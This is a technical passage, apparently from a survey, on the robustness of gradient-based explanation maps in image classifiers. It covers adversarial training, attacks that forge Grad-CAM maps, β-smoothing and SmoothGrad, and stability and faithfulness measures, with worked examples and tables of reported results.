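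### Alignment with the picture

Etmann and colleagues measure how closely a gradient map resembles the picture by its alignment:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla S(x)|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|},$$

where $S$ is the score of the predicted class. This is the length of the picture times the absolute cosine of the angle between picture and map. It is large if the map looks like the picture or its negative, and close to zero if the map looks like noise.

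For a linear two-class classifier whose label is the sign of $w \cdot x$, the alignment is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. To flip the label, a perturbation has to cancel the score, so $|w \cdot \delta|$ must reach $|w \cdot x|$. Since $|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|\,\|\delta\|$, the perturbation must be at least $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|$ long. The choice $\delta = -(w \cdot x)\,w/\|w\|^2$ has exactly this length and brings the score to zero. The gradient of the score is $w$, so

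$$\text{distance to the boundary} = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} = \alpha(x).$$

A linear classifier is therefore most robust at a given picture when its weights and its gradient map are a copy of that picture.

Adding a constant term to the score can break the equality between alignment and distance to the decision boundary. If the score is $w \cdot x + b$, the distance becomes $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$, but the alignment stays the same. For example, if $w \cdot x = 2$, $b = -1.9$ and $\|w\| = 1$, the alignment is 2 but the distance is only 0.1.

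ReLU networks without constant terms keep part of the result. Multiplying every pixel by a positive number $t$ multiplies their scores by $t$, and differentiating $S(tx) = t\,S(x)$ at $t = 1$ gives $S(x) = x \cdot \nabla S(x)$. For two classes, the distance that one would estimate from the slope, $|S(x)| / \|\nabla S(x)\|$, then equals the alignment. With more classes, this holds for the difference between the winning score and that of the nearest rival, which is not the score that people usually explain. Real networks also have constants $b_k$ in their layers, and these add a second term:

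$$S(x) = x \cdot \nabla S(x) + \sum_k b_k\, \frac{\partial S}{\partial b_k}.$$

To test the link, Etmann and colleagues varied the networks' robustness by penalising the squared length of the loss gradient, not by adversarial training. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with penalties of different strengths, trained 16 smaller networks on MNIST, and attacked 1,000 images per network. The median alignment rose with the median distance to the nearest adversarial example on ImageNet, but on MNIST it rose at first and then levelled off.

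On MNIST, individual digits with better-aligned maps were also harder to attack, but individual ImageNet pictures showed no visible correlation within any network. So a clear map of a photograph is some evidence that the network is robust in general, but not that this photograph's label is hard to change. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to non-linearity, since ImageNet is a much harder problem and needs a less linear network. They conjecture that the penalty made their ImageNet networks more linear as well as more robust, which would strengthen the link between alignment and distance.

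Alignment is also an imperfect measure of clarity. It depends on how the brightness values are scaled and shifted, and a pixel with value zero adds nothing to $x \cdot \nabla S(x)$, even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

### A clear map can be unstable

Alignment describes the map at one picture, whereas explanation robustness depends on the maps of all the pictures nearby. A constructed example separates the two. Take a photograph with a dog on the left and a cat on the right, with brightness measured from mid-grey. Let $a$ be the photograph with the cat's half blanked out and $b$ the photograph with the dog's half blanked out, and suppose that both have length $r$. A classifier uses the score

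$$S(x) = \max(a \cdot x,\; b \cdot x)$$

and labels a picture "animal" if the score is positive.

For the full photograph, $x = a + b$, the two products are equal. Raising the contrast of the dog's half by an invisible amount makes $a \cdot x$ larger, and the gradient map becomes a perfect picture of the dog. The same change to the cat's half gives a perfect picture of the cat. Both maps are clear and have a cosine of 0.71 with the photograph, but they are at right angles to each other. The label is still extremely robust, because changing it requires pushing both products below zero. The shortest perturbation that does so has the same length as the photograph and turns the image uniform grey.

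So robust labels and clear maps do not guarantee stable maps. Experiments that attack the maps can test whether these properties occur together in trained networks.

### Training for stable maps

*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) introduced one of the first training methods aimed at keeping maps stable under attack. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} s\big(\mathrm{IG}(x, x+\delta)\big) \Big].$$

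Here $\mathrm{IG}(x, x+\delta)$ is the integrated gradients map of the loss, with the original picture as the baseline and the perturbed picture as the input. It divides the change in the loss among the pixels. The function $s$ measures the size of this map, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

Ordinary adversarial training is a special case. The entries of the map add up to $L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - L(\theta, x, y)$, by completeness. If $s$ is the plain sum and $\lambda = 1$, the original loss cancels, leaving $\max_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, the objective of Mądry and colleagues. *Robust Attribution Regularization* calls this a weak version because large contributions can cancel. If a perturbation makes one pixel contribute +3 to the loss and another −3, the plain sum is 0 and training doesn't penalize the change, whereas the sum of absolute values is 6.

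Gradient penalties are also a special case. Replacing the average slope along the path with the slope at the original picture and summing absolute values gives a maximum penalty of $\varepsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1$.

The sum of absolute contributions is always at least as large as the change in the loss. Keeping the sum small therefore protects both the label and the map, while keeping the loss steady does not necessarily protect the map. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) likewise treats robust attribution as an extension of robust prediction. If this theory is right, training for robust maps should help labels more reliably than training for robust labels helps maps. The most detailed experiment so far, which used a different kind of map, found the opposite.

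### Map attacks on adversarially trained networks

In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) attacked the Grad-CAM maps of networks with and without defences. They trained three copies of ResNet20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned them with each defence. They ran the attacks for 500 signed steps within a budget of 8/255 and retuned the attack settings for every defended network.

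The main attack on maps tried to make the map show a bright square without changing the label. Seven people judged how close a sample of maps came to the square, and their majority votes determined how close a map had to be to count as forged. A second attack also kept the label but tried to change the map as much as possible, without aiming for a particular pattern.

The comparison includes three forms of adversarial training that do not use maps: the method of Mądry and colleagues, TRADES, and MART. TRADES trains on clean pictures and adds a penalty if the network's probabilities change under attack. MART is similar but applies this penalty more strongly to pictures that are harder for the network to classify. All three were trained on label attacks of only seven steps.

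Two other defences were designed for maps. ATEX trains on pictures perturbed at right angles to the gradient, and CRC penalises changes in the map under random noise. Neither searches for the worst perturbation. Hahnemann and colleagues also built their own defences. They added map terms to the three forms of adversarial training and trained on attacks that alter maps.

| Training | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy, label attack | Lowest accuracy, any attack | Forged maps, label kept | Largest map change, label kept |
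|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.329 |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 76.1% | 45.5% | 35.0% | 0.3% | 0.021 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 41.2% | 31.2% | 0.3% | 0.023 |
| MART | 74.6% | 49.1% | 38.0% | 0.1% | 0.017 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 10.6% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 0.098 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 9.9% | 1.3% | 38.4% | 0.175 |
| TRADES with map terms, trained on forged squares | 88.1% | 9.6% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.040 |
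| TRADES with map terms, trained on any map change | 85.3% | 20.8% | 14.7% | 2.9% | 0.037 |

The last column gives the average squared difference per pixel between the maps before and after the second attack. The "lowest accuracy" column covers the label attack and three attacks that change the label while also trying to control the map.

Ordinary adversarial training reduced the rate of forged maps from 99.8% to between 0.1% and 0.3%, although it never used maps. When the attacker aimed for any change to the map rather than a square, the attacked maps still had an average correlation of 0.86 to 0.89 with the clean ones, compared with −0.47 for the undefended networks. When the attacker aimed for both a wrong label and a square, many of the adversarially trained networks' labels became wrong, but at most 0.1% of their maps were successfully forged.

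Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 12 to 17 percentage points. The maps of clean pictures also changed somewhat, with a correlation of 0.71 to 0.78 between the old and new networks. Comparing the old and new maps matters because a network that showed the same map for every picture would be perfectly stable. Hahnemann and colleagues point out that the penalty of *Robust Attribution Regularization*, when adapted to other explanation methods, would not penalize such a network, since it compares the network's maps only with each other.

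ATEX and CRC did much worse, but the test was unfavourable to them. Their designers had mostly evaluated them on gradient maps and related methods, whereas Hahnemann and colleagues tested them on Grad-CAM using the published settings.

Most of the new defences with map terms also disappointed. They took about six times as long to train, and some failed against the attack they had trained on. Mądry and colleagues' method with a map term still let through 99.9% of forged squares, and the adapted version of *Robust Attribution Regularization* let through 98.3%. Hahnemann and colleagues report that they couldn't find good training settings for these cases, so the failures may be due more to the settings than to the idea of training on map attacks. TRADES with map terms, however, matched ordinary adversarial training on forged squares and kept 88.1% accuracy on clean pictures, so it was arguably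 the better defence for someone who cares only about that attack.

They conclude that explanation-aware training currently brings little or no benefit over ordinary adversarial training, and they say the reasons remain unclear. They tested one explanation method and one small architecture on 32-by-32-pixel images. They expect the result to extend to larger networks but leave that test to others because of the computing time required. The study took about 16,320 hours on data-centre graphics processors.

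### Stable maps with fragile labels

The same experiment shows that robust labels protect explanations better than robust explanations protect labels. ATEX and CRC prevented more than half of the forgeries, but their accuracy under the label attack was only about 10%. The difference is clearest for TRADES with map terms. When it was trained on forged squares, its maps were nearly impossible to forge and changed little under the second attack, yet only 9.6% of its labels survived the label attack. When it was trained on arbitrary map changes instead, 20.8% of its labels survived.

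Even these figures are too high, because attacks that also had a goal for the map left fewer labels correct than the attack on labels alone, with the same budget. This is probably because they aimed for the most probable wrong class, while the label attack only pushed away from the correct one. Against the most successful attack, the two versions of TRADES with map terms kept 2.9% and 14.7% of labels.

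This outcome makes sense because the attacks used in training kept each picture on its correct label, so the networks got little training against attacks that change it. A steady Grad-CAM map for the predicted class also does not limit the scores of other classes. The inequality behind *Robust Attribution Regularization* does not apply, because differences between two Grad-CAM maps do not add up to the change in the loss.

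Two methods from 2026 train for labels and maps together, but neither shows how much one helps the other. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds two main terms to the ordinary loss. An adversarial term penalises changes in the probabilities and the Grad-CAM map under a label attack. A guidance term trains the map to resemble a greyscale copy of the picture, an easily obtained substitute for human annotations.

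When Chen and colleagues removed the adversarial term from their ResNet-50, accuracy under attack fell from 56% to 11% on LabelMe, a set of everyday photographs, and from 42% to 4% on pictures from one wildlife camera. Removing the guidance term hardly changed either figure. A map that resembles the picture is therefore not enough to make labels robust. However, the adversarial term has both a label part and a map part, and Chen and colleagues removed them together, so the comparison does not show which part made the labels more robust. They also show maps under label attack but do not measure the effect of an attack aimed at the maps.

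In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) use LIME to find features that look irrelevant or whose importance is unstable. They mask these features, penalise the network's sensitivity to them, and add adversarial training with the one-step sign attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.01 rose from 44% for an ordinary network to 71%. Adversarial training alone would also raise this accuracy, and they don't compare their method with it, so the contribution of the explanations is unknown.

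### Gradient maps and the learning rate

A ResNet averages each of its last grids of activations and feeds the averages into a single linear layer, so the slope of a score with respect to each grid is a fixed weight. A Grad-CAM map of the score can therefore change only if those activations change. A gradient map changes when the slopes with respect to the pixels change, so results for Grad-CAM may not hold for gradient maps.

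Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks on Imagenette in several ways and compared their gradient maps using the sensitivity measure introduced earlier. A lower value means a steadier gradient.

| Training | ResNet-50, sensitivity | ResNet-50, accuracy | Vision transformer, sensitivity | Vision transformer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 ± 0.5 | 77% | 0.11 ± 0.1 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 ± 0.3 | 78% | 0.08 ± 0.0 | 68% |
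| Gradient penalty | 0.11 ± 0.3 | 84% | 0.08 ± 0.1 | 74% |
| Larger learning rate | 0.10 ± 0.2 | 83% | 0.07 ± 0.0 | 73% |

The numbers after ± are the spread. Assuming the measure's penalty for changing the output is again small, adversarial training reduced the average turn of the ResNet-50's gradient from about 35 degrees to 12, and the gradient penalty and the larger learning rate each reduced it to about 6. The spread exceeds the average for all three treated ResNets, so some gradients still turned much further. Even without treatment, the vision transformer's gradients were as steady as those of the best ResNets, so there was little to improve.

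Adversarial training also made gradient maps more stable, but it wasn't the most effective method. It was probably a weaker form than the ones Hahnemann and colleagues used, since the computation listed for it is that of a one-step attack. The comparison reports accuracy on clean pictures but not under attack, so it cannot show whether the networks with the most stable maps also had the most robust labels.

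The gradient penalty is similar to the one Etmann and colleagues used to make labels more robust. The effect of the learning rate is more surprising, because the size of the training steps has no obvious connection with explanations. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain it in two stages. Near a minimum, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta h$ along a direction in parameter space where the loss has curvature $h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training with a large learning rate can settle only where the loss is fairly flat in the parameters.

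The second stage connects parameters with pixels. Suppose that the first layer computes $Wx$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to the weights then has length $\|g\|\,\|x\|$, and the gradient with respect to the picture is $W^\top g$. Therefore

$$\|\nabla_x L\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\, \|\nabla_W L\|.$$

If small changes in the weights barely change the loss, small changes in the picture also barely change it, unless the weights are large. Mehrpanah and colleagues derive a comparable result for curvature. Their result assumes that training is close to convergence, that the loss is smooth, and that a certain ratio of layer quantities does not fall as the learning rate rises.

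Stability alone is a poor criterion here as well. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function in an already trained ResNet-50 reduced sensitivity to 0.00, but it also reduced accuracy to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

### Lower curvature as the reason

The carry-over may occur simply because adversarial training flattens the network. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* found that this training considerably lowers the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. Penalising the curvature directly, without adversarial training, made labels about as robust as adversarial training does.

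A quadratic approximation shows why flatness helps labels. Suppose the loss has a gradient of length $G$ and curvature $\nu$ along it. A step of length $t$ in that direction raises the loss by about $Gt + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu t^2$. If the label flips once the loss has risen by $c$, the step must have length

$$t = \frac{2c}{G + \sqrt{G^2 + 2\nu c}}.$$

With $G = c = 1$, the attacker needs a step of length 1 if the curvature is zero, 0.36 if it is 10, and 0.13 if it is 100. Reducing the curvature of the loss therefore means the attacker needs a larger step. Curvature also makes a gradient map change direction as the input changes.

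This explanation has two gaps. The first is that software normalises maps, so a map's fragility depends on the curvature of the score relative to the length of its gradient. If adversarial training simply divided every score by ten, the gradient and the Hessian would also shrink to a tenth, and the displayed map would be just as fragile, even though the loss might look much flatter. Mehrpanah and colleagues compare gradients scaled to length 1, so the drop they measured from 0.61 to 0.21 shows that adversarial training did more than shrink the scores.

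The second gap concerns Grad-CAM. When its weights are fixed, the map changes with the activations, and this can happen even if the score is a linear function of the pixels. Its stability in Hahnemann and colleagues' networks therefore requires activations that react weakly to perturbations, which low curvature alone does not ensure.

Flatness also doesn't explain why labels stayed fragile in networks with stable maps. Even with zero curvature, the formula gives a step of only $c/G$, which is tiny if the gradient is large.

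### Faint features as the reason

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are predictive but imperceptible patterns that small perturbations can reverse. To demonstrate this, they trained networks on adversarial examples paired with the attacker's wrong label. For example, they perturbed a picture of a dog until a network classified it as a cat, then added it to the new training set with the label "cat". These labels look wrong to a person, but networks trained on them still classified ordinary test pictures well. Conversely, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) recounts that networks trained in the ordinary way on a dataset with only robust features became fairly robust.

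In a linear classifier, adversarial training removes faint features. Its loss contains the term $\varepsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)$, which training makes as small as possible. Suppose that pixel $i$ is on average brighter by $\mu_i$ in one class and darker by $\mu_i$ in the other. Giving it a weight of size $|w_i|$ lowers the term by $\mu_i |w_i|$ on average but raises it by $\varepsilon |w_i|$, so the weight helps only if $\mu_i$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, or about 0.031, weighting a pixel with an average signal of 0.01 raises the term more than it lowers it, however reliable the signal is.

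This explains why the maps are clear, since only pixels with a strong signal keep their weights. It does not yet explain why they are stable, because a linear classifier's map was stable from the start. In the earlier network with one unit for each half of the picture, a difference of 0.001 per pixel decided which half the map highlighted. If an attacker darkens every pixel by 0.002, that network's score falls from 5.013 to 0.007. With a rival class fixed at −1, the label stays the same, but the loss rises from 0.002 to 0.31. Adversarial training would penalise this rise and so discourage the network from adding up thousands of invisible differences, a sum the attacker also needs to move the map.

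The argument makes it plausible that one kind of training protects both labels and explanations, but there are exceptions. The dog-and-cat classifier relies on strong, visible patterns, so adversarial training would probably do little to change it. Adversarial training would probably not change the rapid ripples from the previous section much either.

Later work questions how much non-robust features explain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes adversarial examples that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* doubts that the features are useful in general, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones,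 for instance as small patterns that occur together with a visible shape. If so, adversarial training could not simply remove the non-robust features and keep the robust ones.

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that perturbations that look like noise can contain features people recognize. For each of 200 ImageNet pictures, the researchers averaged 2,700 perturbations, made with 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of the picture. Averaging cancelled the noise and revealed shapes, usually a negative of the object in the picture. People who saw only the averaged perturbation picked the right class from 20 options 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The averaged perturbations were also strong attacks, reducing the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%.

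An ordinary network may therefore already respond to the visible object, but noise in its gradient hides this. Menn and colleagues suggest that their finding helps explain why adversarial training improves explanations. On this view, the training makes maps clearer at least partly by suppressing the noise. They do not rule out other causes of adversarial examples.

The claim that stable maps require robust features is not part of either version of the feature account. TRADES with map terms kept its Grad-CAM maps stable while most of its labels remained easy to flip, so it presumably still relied on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. Nobody has tested this directly. One test would be to build training sets with and without non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues did, and attack the resulting networks' maps instead of their labels.

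## Is the network at fault, or the explanation method?

Adversarial training and gradient penalties make maps more stable by changing the network. A developer could instead keep the network and compute the map differently. Researchers disagree about whether the network or the explanation method needs fixing.

### Three positions

Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network. The perturbed picture is a different input, and its gradient map correctly shows how sensitive the score is to changes in that input, so the method is "doing what it is supposed to do". They therefore suggest fixing the network, for example by limiting its non-linearity during training or by restricting its inputs to a few discrete values.

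The earlier network with one hidden unit for each half of the picture supports them. With ReLU units, a shift of half a grey level moved the whole map from the left half to the right. Both maps are accurate, because slightly raising a pixel raises the score only in the left half before the attack and only in the right half after it.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola see the problem in the explanation. They think it may be naive to expect one map, computed at one point, to explain a complex model, and they recommend looking at how the model behaves in a neighbourhood of that point. The same example also supports their view. The first map gives the correct slope at the original picture but is misleading about a picture half a grey level away. Someone who relied on it would expect the attacker's change to lower the score by 10, but the score stays at 5.

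The two sides agree on the facts but differ over what an explanation is for. The remedy also doesn't have to target the part at fault. In *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, Lim, Lee and Kim mainly blame the networks' jagged decision boundaries, but they repair the explanation because adversarial training is not always possible.

An unstable map can result from a weak explanation method or a badly trained network. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests don't separate these two causes, and they want a measure that evaluates only the method.

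### Smoothing the explanation and leaving the network alone

If the explanation method is responsible for at least part of the instability, a different method should give steadier maps for the same network. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this with β-smoothing, the remedy that their Theorem 1 suggests. The original ReLU network still chooses the label $c$, but the map comes from a copy with the same weights and softplus units:

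$$c = \arg\max_k S_k(x), \qquad R(x) = \nabla S_c^{(\beta)}(x).$$

They find that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well, far below the values with which their attacks imitated ReLU.

An older method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of $N$ noisy copies of the picture:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla S_c(x - \eta_j),$$

where each $\eta_j$ is random noise. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives the reasoning behind it: the slope may fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, so its average over a neighbourhood is more meaningful than its value at one point.

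Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods agree for a single ReLU unit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\nabla\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot (x - \eta))\big] = \nabla\, \mathrm{softplus}_{\beta/\|w\|}(w \cdot x), \qquad p_\beta(\eta) = \frac{\beta}{(e^{\beta\eta/2} + e^{-\beta\eta/2})^2}.$$

The slope of ReLU is a step from 0 to 1, so the average slope over noisy copies depends on the probability that a copy lands where the slope is 1. For noise with the bell-shaped density $p_\beta$, this probability follows the same S-curve as the slope of softplus. The proof has a small gap because it adds independent noise of this kind to every pixel and then assumes that the noise along $w$ has the same distribution. This is exactly true only if $w$ has a single non-zero entry. With many similar weights, the error in the slope is at most about 0.02.

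A more serious limitation is that a one-unit network always has the same map after normalisation, so it needs no protection. The result does, however, extend to sums of units whose weight vectors have equal length, such as the two-half network. For deeper networks, Dombrowski and colleagues report only that the maps look similar. Lim and colleagues call the two methods identical, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports.

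The two-half network shows how strong the smoothing has to be. The last column gives the standard deviation of the noise that SmoothGrad would need to have roughly the same effect.

| Units used for the map | Left half's share before the attack | Left half's share after | Matching noise per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100% | 0% | none |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 6.5 grey levels |
| Softplus, β = 0.1 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 65 grey levels |
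| Softplus, β = 0.01 | 51.2% | 48.8% | 654 grey levels |

The noise has to be this large because, unlike the attacker's shifts, random changes mostly cancel.

On VGG-16, Dombrowski and colleagues first smoothed the maps of pictures they had already manipulated. As they lowered $\beta$, the maps looked less like the attacker's target and more like the original map. This happened with all six explanation methods, and adding more noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. But these attacks targeted the unsmoothed map, and an attacker who knew about the smoothing would target the smoothed one.

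They therefore ran 100 attacks on the smoothed maps themselves, with $\beta = 0.8$. For all six methods, the manipulated maps resembled their targets less than they did without smoothing, while the changes to the pictures were about as visible or slightly more so. SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies did about as well in tests on gradient maps and layer-wise relevance propagation. β-smoothing needs less computation, since it takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50 of each.

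Smoothing made manipulation harder but not impossible, though the comparison was not quite even. For five of the six methods, the search against the β-smoothed map took at most 40% as many steps as the search against the plain map, and the steps were smaller. But the attacks on SmoothGrad took as many steps as those on the plain maps, and the steps were larger, so a weaker search probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

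### Does the smoothed map still explain the original network?

SmoothGrad uses only gradients of the original network, so its map correctly estimates that network's average slope around the picture. β-smoothing doesn't guarantee this in a deep network, because it takes the gradient of a modified copy that isn't used for classification.

The copy's gradient map can differ considerably from the original's. Dombrowski and colleagues note that at small $\beta$ the map becomes more like those from guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution. On DenseNet-121, it no longer resembled the ReLU map when $\beta$ was below 30, which is far above the recommended value.

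Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call this difference an "explanation gap". They argue that the grain in a gradient map is not noise to be cleaned away, because it reflects the network's reliance on fine detail. They measure the grain by the expected frequency,

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, P(\omega)\, d\omega,$$

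where $P(\omega)$ is the strength of patterns with spatial frequency $\omega$ in the map. A map with rapid changes from pixel to pixel has a high value. The explanation gap is the difference in expected frequency between the original network's map and the smoothed one. It can reveal that smoothing has removed detail, but a gap of zero would not prove that two maps agree. A map and its mirror image have the same expected frequency and highlight opposite sides of the picture.

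Their alternative is to train the network with a smoothed ReLU from the start. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, networks with smoother units had gradient maps with lower expected frequency. Because the smooth network also makes the predictions, its plain gradient map needs no substitute. But this changes the network again, which β-smoothing was meant to avoid.

Whether a smoothed map is wrong also depends on how large a change the user has in mind. In the two-half network, the map with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the right half 38% of the importance, although a small change to any right-hand pixel leaves the score at 5. But raising every pixel on the right by one grey level lifts the score to about 20. Unlike the plain map, the smoothed map at least shows that the right half can matter.

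### Inputs that are similar to the network

Kiourti and colleagues try to tell whether the explanation method or the network is at fault by changing which inputs a test compares. They point out that pictures that look alike to a person may not be alike to the network. For one picture, the network misclassified about half of the copies with uniform noise of up to 0.05 on the brightness scale, and 85% of those with noise of up to 0.06. If the explanation maps of such copies differ, the network may be the reason.

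They count a picture $x'$ as similar to $x$ only if it is close both in its pixels and in the score of the predicted class $c$:

$$|S_c(x') - S_c(x)| \le s, \qquad \|x' - x\|_2 \le r.$$

Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the maps of $x$ and similar pictures:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\|R(x) - R(x')\|_2\big].$$

A low value means the method is stable. The similar pictures come from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes pictures from random numbers and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Here the "real" pictures are about 1,500 copies of $x$, so the generator learns to imitate that one picture. Extra terms in its loss control the label and the score. Every picture needs its own generator, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a CIFAR-10 picture and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

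On each of three datasets, Kiourti and colleagues then compared a well-trained network with one that had seen the training data only once or twice.

| Dataset | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% |

OSR ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both networks. An older sensitivity measure, which compares a picture's map with those of nearby training pictures, ranked them differently for each network. On CIFAR-10, it ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the badly trained one. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third place to last.

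If a stability measure ranks explanation methods in the same order on every network, that is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because the true order can depend on the network. Integrated gradients were more stable than gradient maps on the ImageNet network that Ghorbani and colleagues attacked. For a linear score the order is reversed, because the gradient map stays the same when the input changes. A measure that ranked the two methods in the same order both times would be wrong in one case.

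The definition of similarity is also loose. It matches the score of only one class. If that score is 10 and the only rival class scores 2, the network is almost certain of its label, but if the rival scores 9, the label's probability is only 73%. The experiments also set $s$ to 5, and a change of 5 in one score can change the odds between two classes by a factor of 148. Kiourti and colleagues chose a high value to include as many pictures with the same label as possible, and they do not enforce the pixel limit $r$ directly. The condition therefore comes close to requiring only the same label and a similar appearance.

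Attacks on explanations already meet stricter conditions. Dombrowski and colleagues kept all the network's outputs nearly constant, and the attack on the two-half network doesn't change the score at all. Pictures from both attacks could count as similar under the new definition, yet their maps differ. Kiourti and colleagues' objection applies better to tests that use random noise or neighbouring training pictures.

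OSR is an average, whereas explanation robustness concerns the worst case. If one similar picture in a thousand had a completely different map, the average would hardly change, but an attacker needs only one such picture. The distance also depends on the scale of the map, so dividing every entry by ten makes a method look ten times more stable without changing how the map looks when displayed. Differences in typical scale between methods could partly explain why their order stayed constant, but are unlikely to be the whole reason, since the sensitivity measure uses the same distance and the methods' order changed under that measure.

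### When importance moves by one pixel

Measures that compare maps pixel by pixel can also exaggerate how much a map has changed. If the importance of each top pixel shifts to a pixel next to it, the map looks almost the same, but the overlap between the old and new top pixels can fall to zero. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that researchers have therefore overestimated how fragile maps are.

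They propose to count a pixel as preserved if it lies near a pixel from the other map's top set. Let $A$ and $B$ be the $k$ most important pixels before and after the attack, and let $N_w(A)$ contain every pixel within $w$ rows and columns of a pixel in $A$. The usual overlap and one of the new measures are

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|N_w(A) \cap B|}{k}.$$

The other new measure widens $B$ instead of $A$. For one flower photograph, the top-1,000 overlap after an attack was only 0.14. With $w = 2$, the two new measures gave 0.40 and 0.62. Kamath and colleagues also spread out the selected pixels by skipping the neighbours of each pixel already chosen, which raised one of the values to 0.95. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the average rose from about 40% to over 90% with $w = 1$.

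But widening the sets also raises the score of unrelated maps. If the top 1,000 pixels of two ImageNet maps were placed at random, about 2% would overlap. With $w = 3$, which Kamath and colleagues use for several results, these random maps would score about 63%. Random MNIST maps would score about 70% with $k = 100$ and $w = 1$, so a result over 90% is less impressive than it looks. The top pixels of real maps are clustered, which lowers the chance level, but the score cannot fall as $w$ grows.

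Their survey of human viewers, with its headline figure of 70% against 30%, supports the new measure less clearly than it appears to. Participants saw the maps before and after a perturbation. The 70% includes people who found the two maps the same, people who found them different but still relatable to the picture, and people who preferred the perturbed map, so it does not show that most people saw no difference.

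The criticism is strongest against results for random noise. On an ordinary ResNet-50, noise reduced the top-1,000 overlap of gradient maps to 0.38, while the measure with $w = 3$ stayed at 0.79. The criticism does not account for attacks that move the centre of a map or replace the map of a dog with that of a cat, since these changes cover much more than a pixel or two.

The same noise experiment again shows that an explanation's stability depends on the combination of network and method. Adversarial training on ImageNet lowered the overlap for gradient maps from 0.38 to 0.17 but raised it for DeepLIFT from 0.29 to 0.56. With $w = 3$, it still made gradient maps slightly less stable and DeepLIFT much more stable.

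### Stability against faithfulness

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that if stability is the only goal, the best map is one that is the same for every picture. They measure instability by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map when the picture is altered by up to a given distance. A constant map scores zero on this measure, and it would also score zero on OSR and on the ratio of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola.

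Yeh and colleagues therefore add a measure of faithfulness, called infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot R(x) - (S(x) - S(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the picture. The first term is the score change that the map predicts, and the second is the actual change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes infidelity and max-sensitivity as standard measures.

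Both can be calculated for the two-half network with ReLU units. Suppose the brightness of each half moves up or down at random, either by 0.0002 per pixel (a twentieth of a grey level) or by 0.004 (about one level).

| Map | Left half's share, before and after the attack | Infidelity, changes of 0.0002 | Infidelity, changes of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 100% → 0% | 0 | 338 |
| β-smoothed, β = 0.1 | 62% → 38% | 0.29 | 225 |
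| Constant, slope ½ everywhere | 50% → 50% | 0.50 | 238 |

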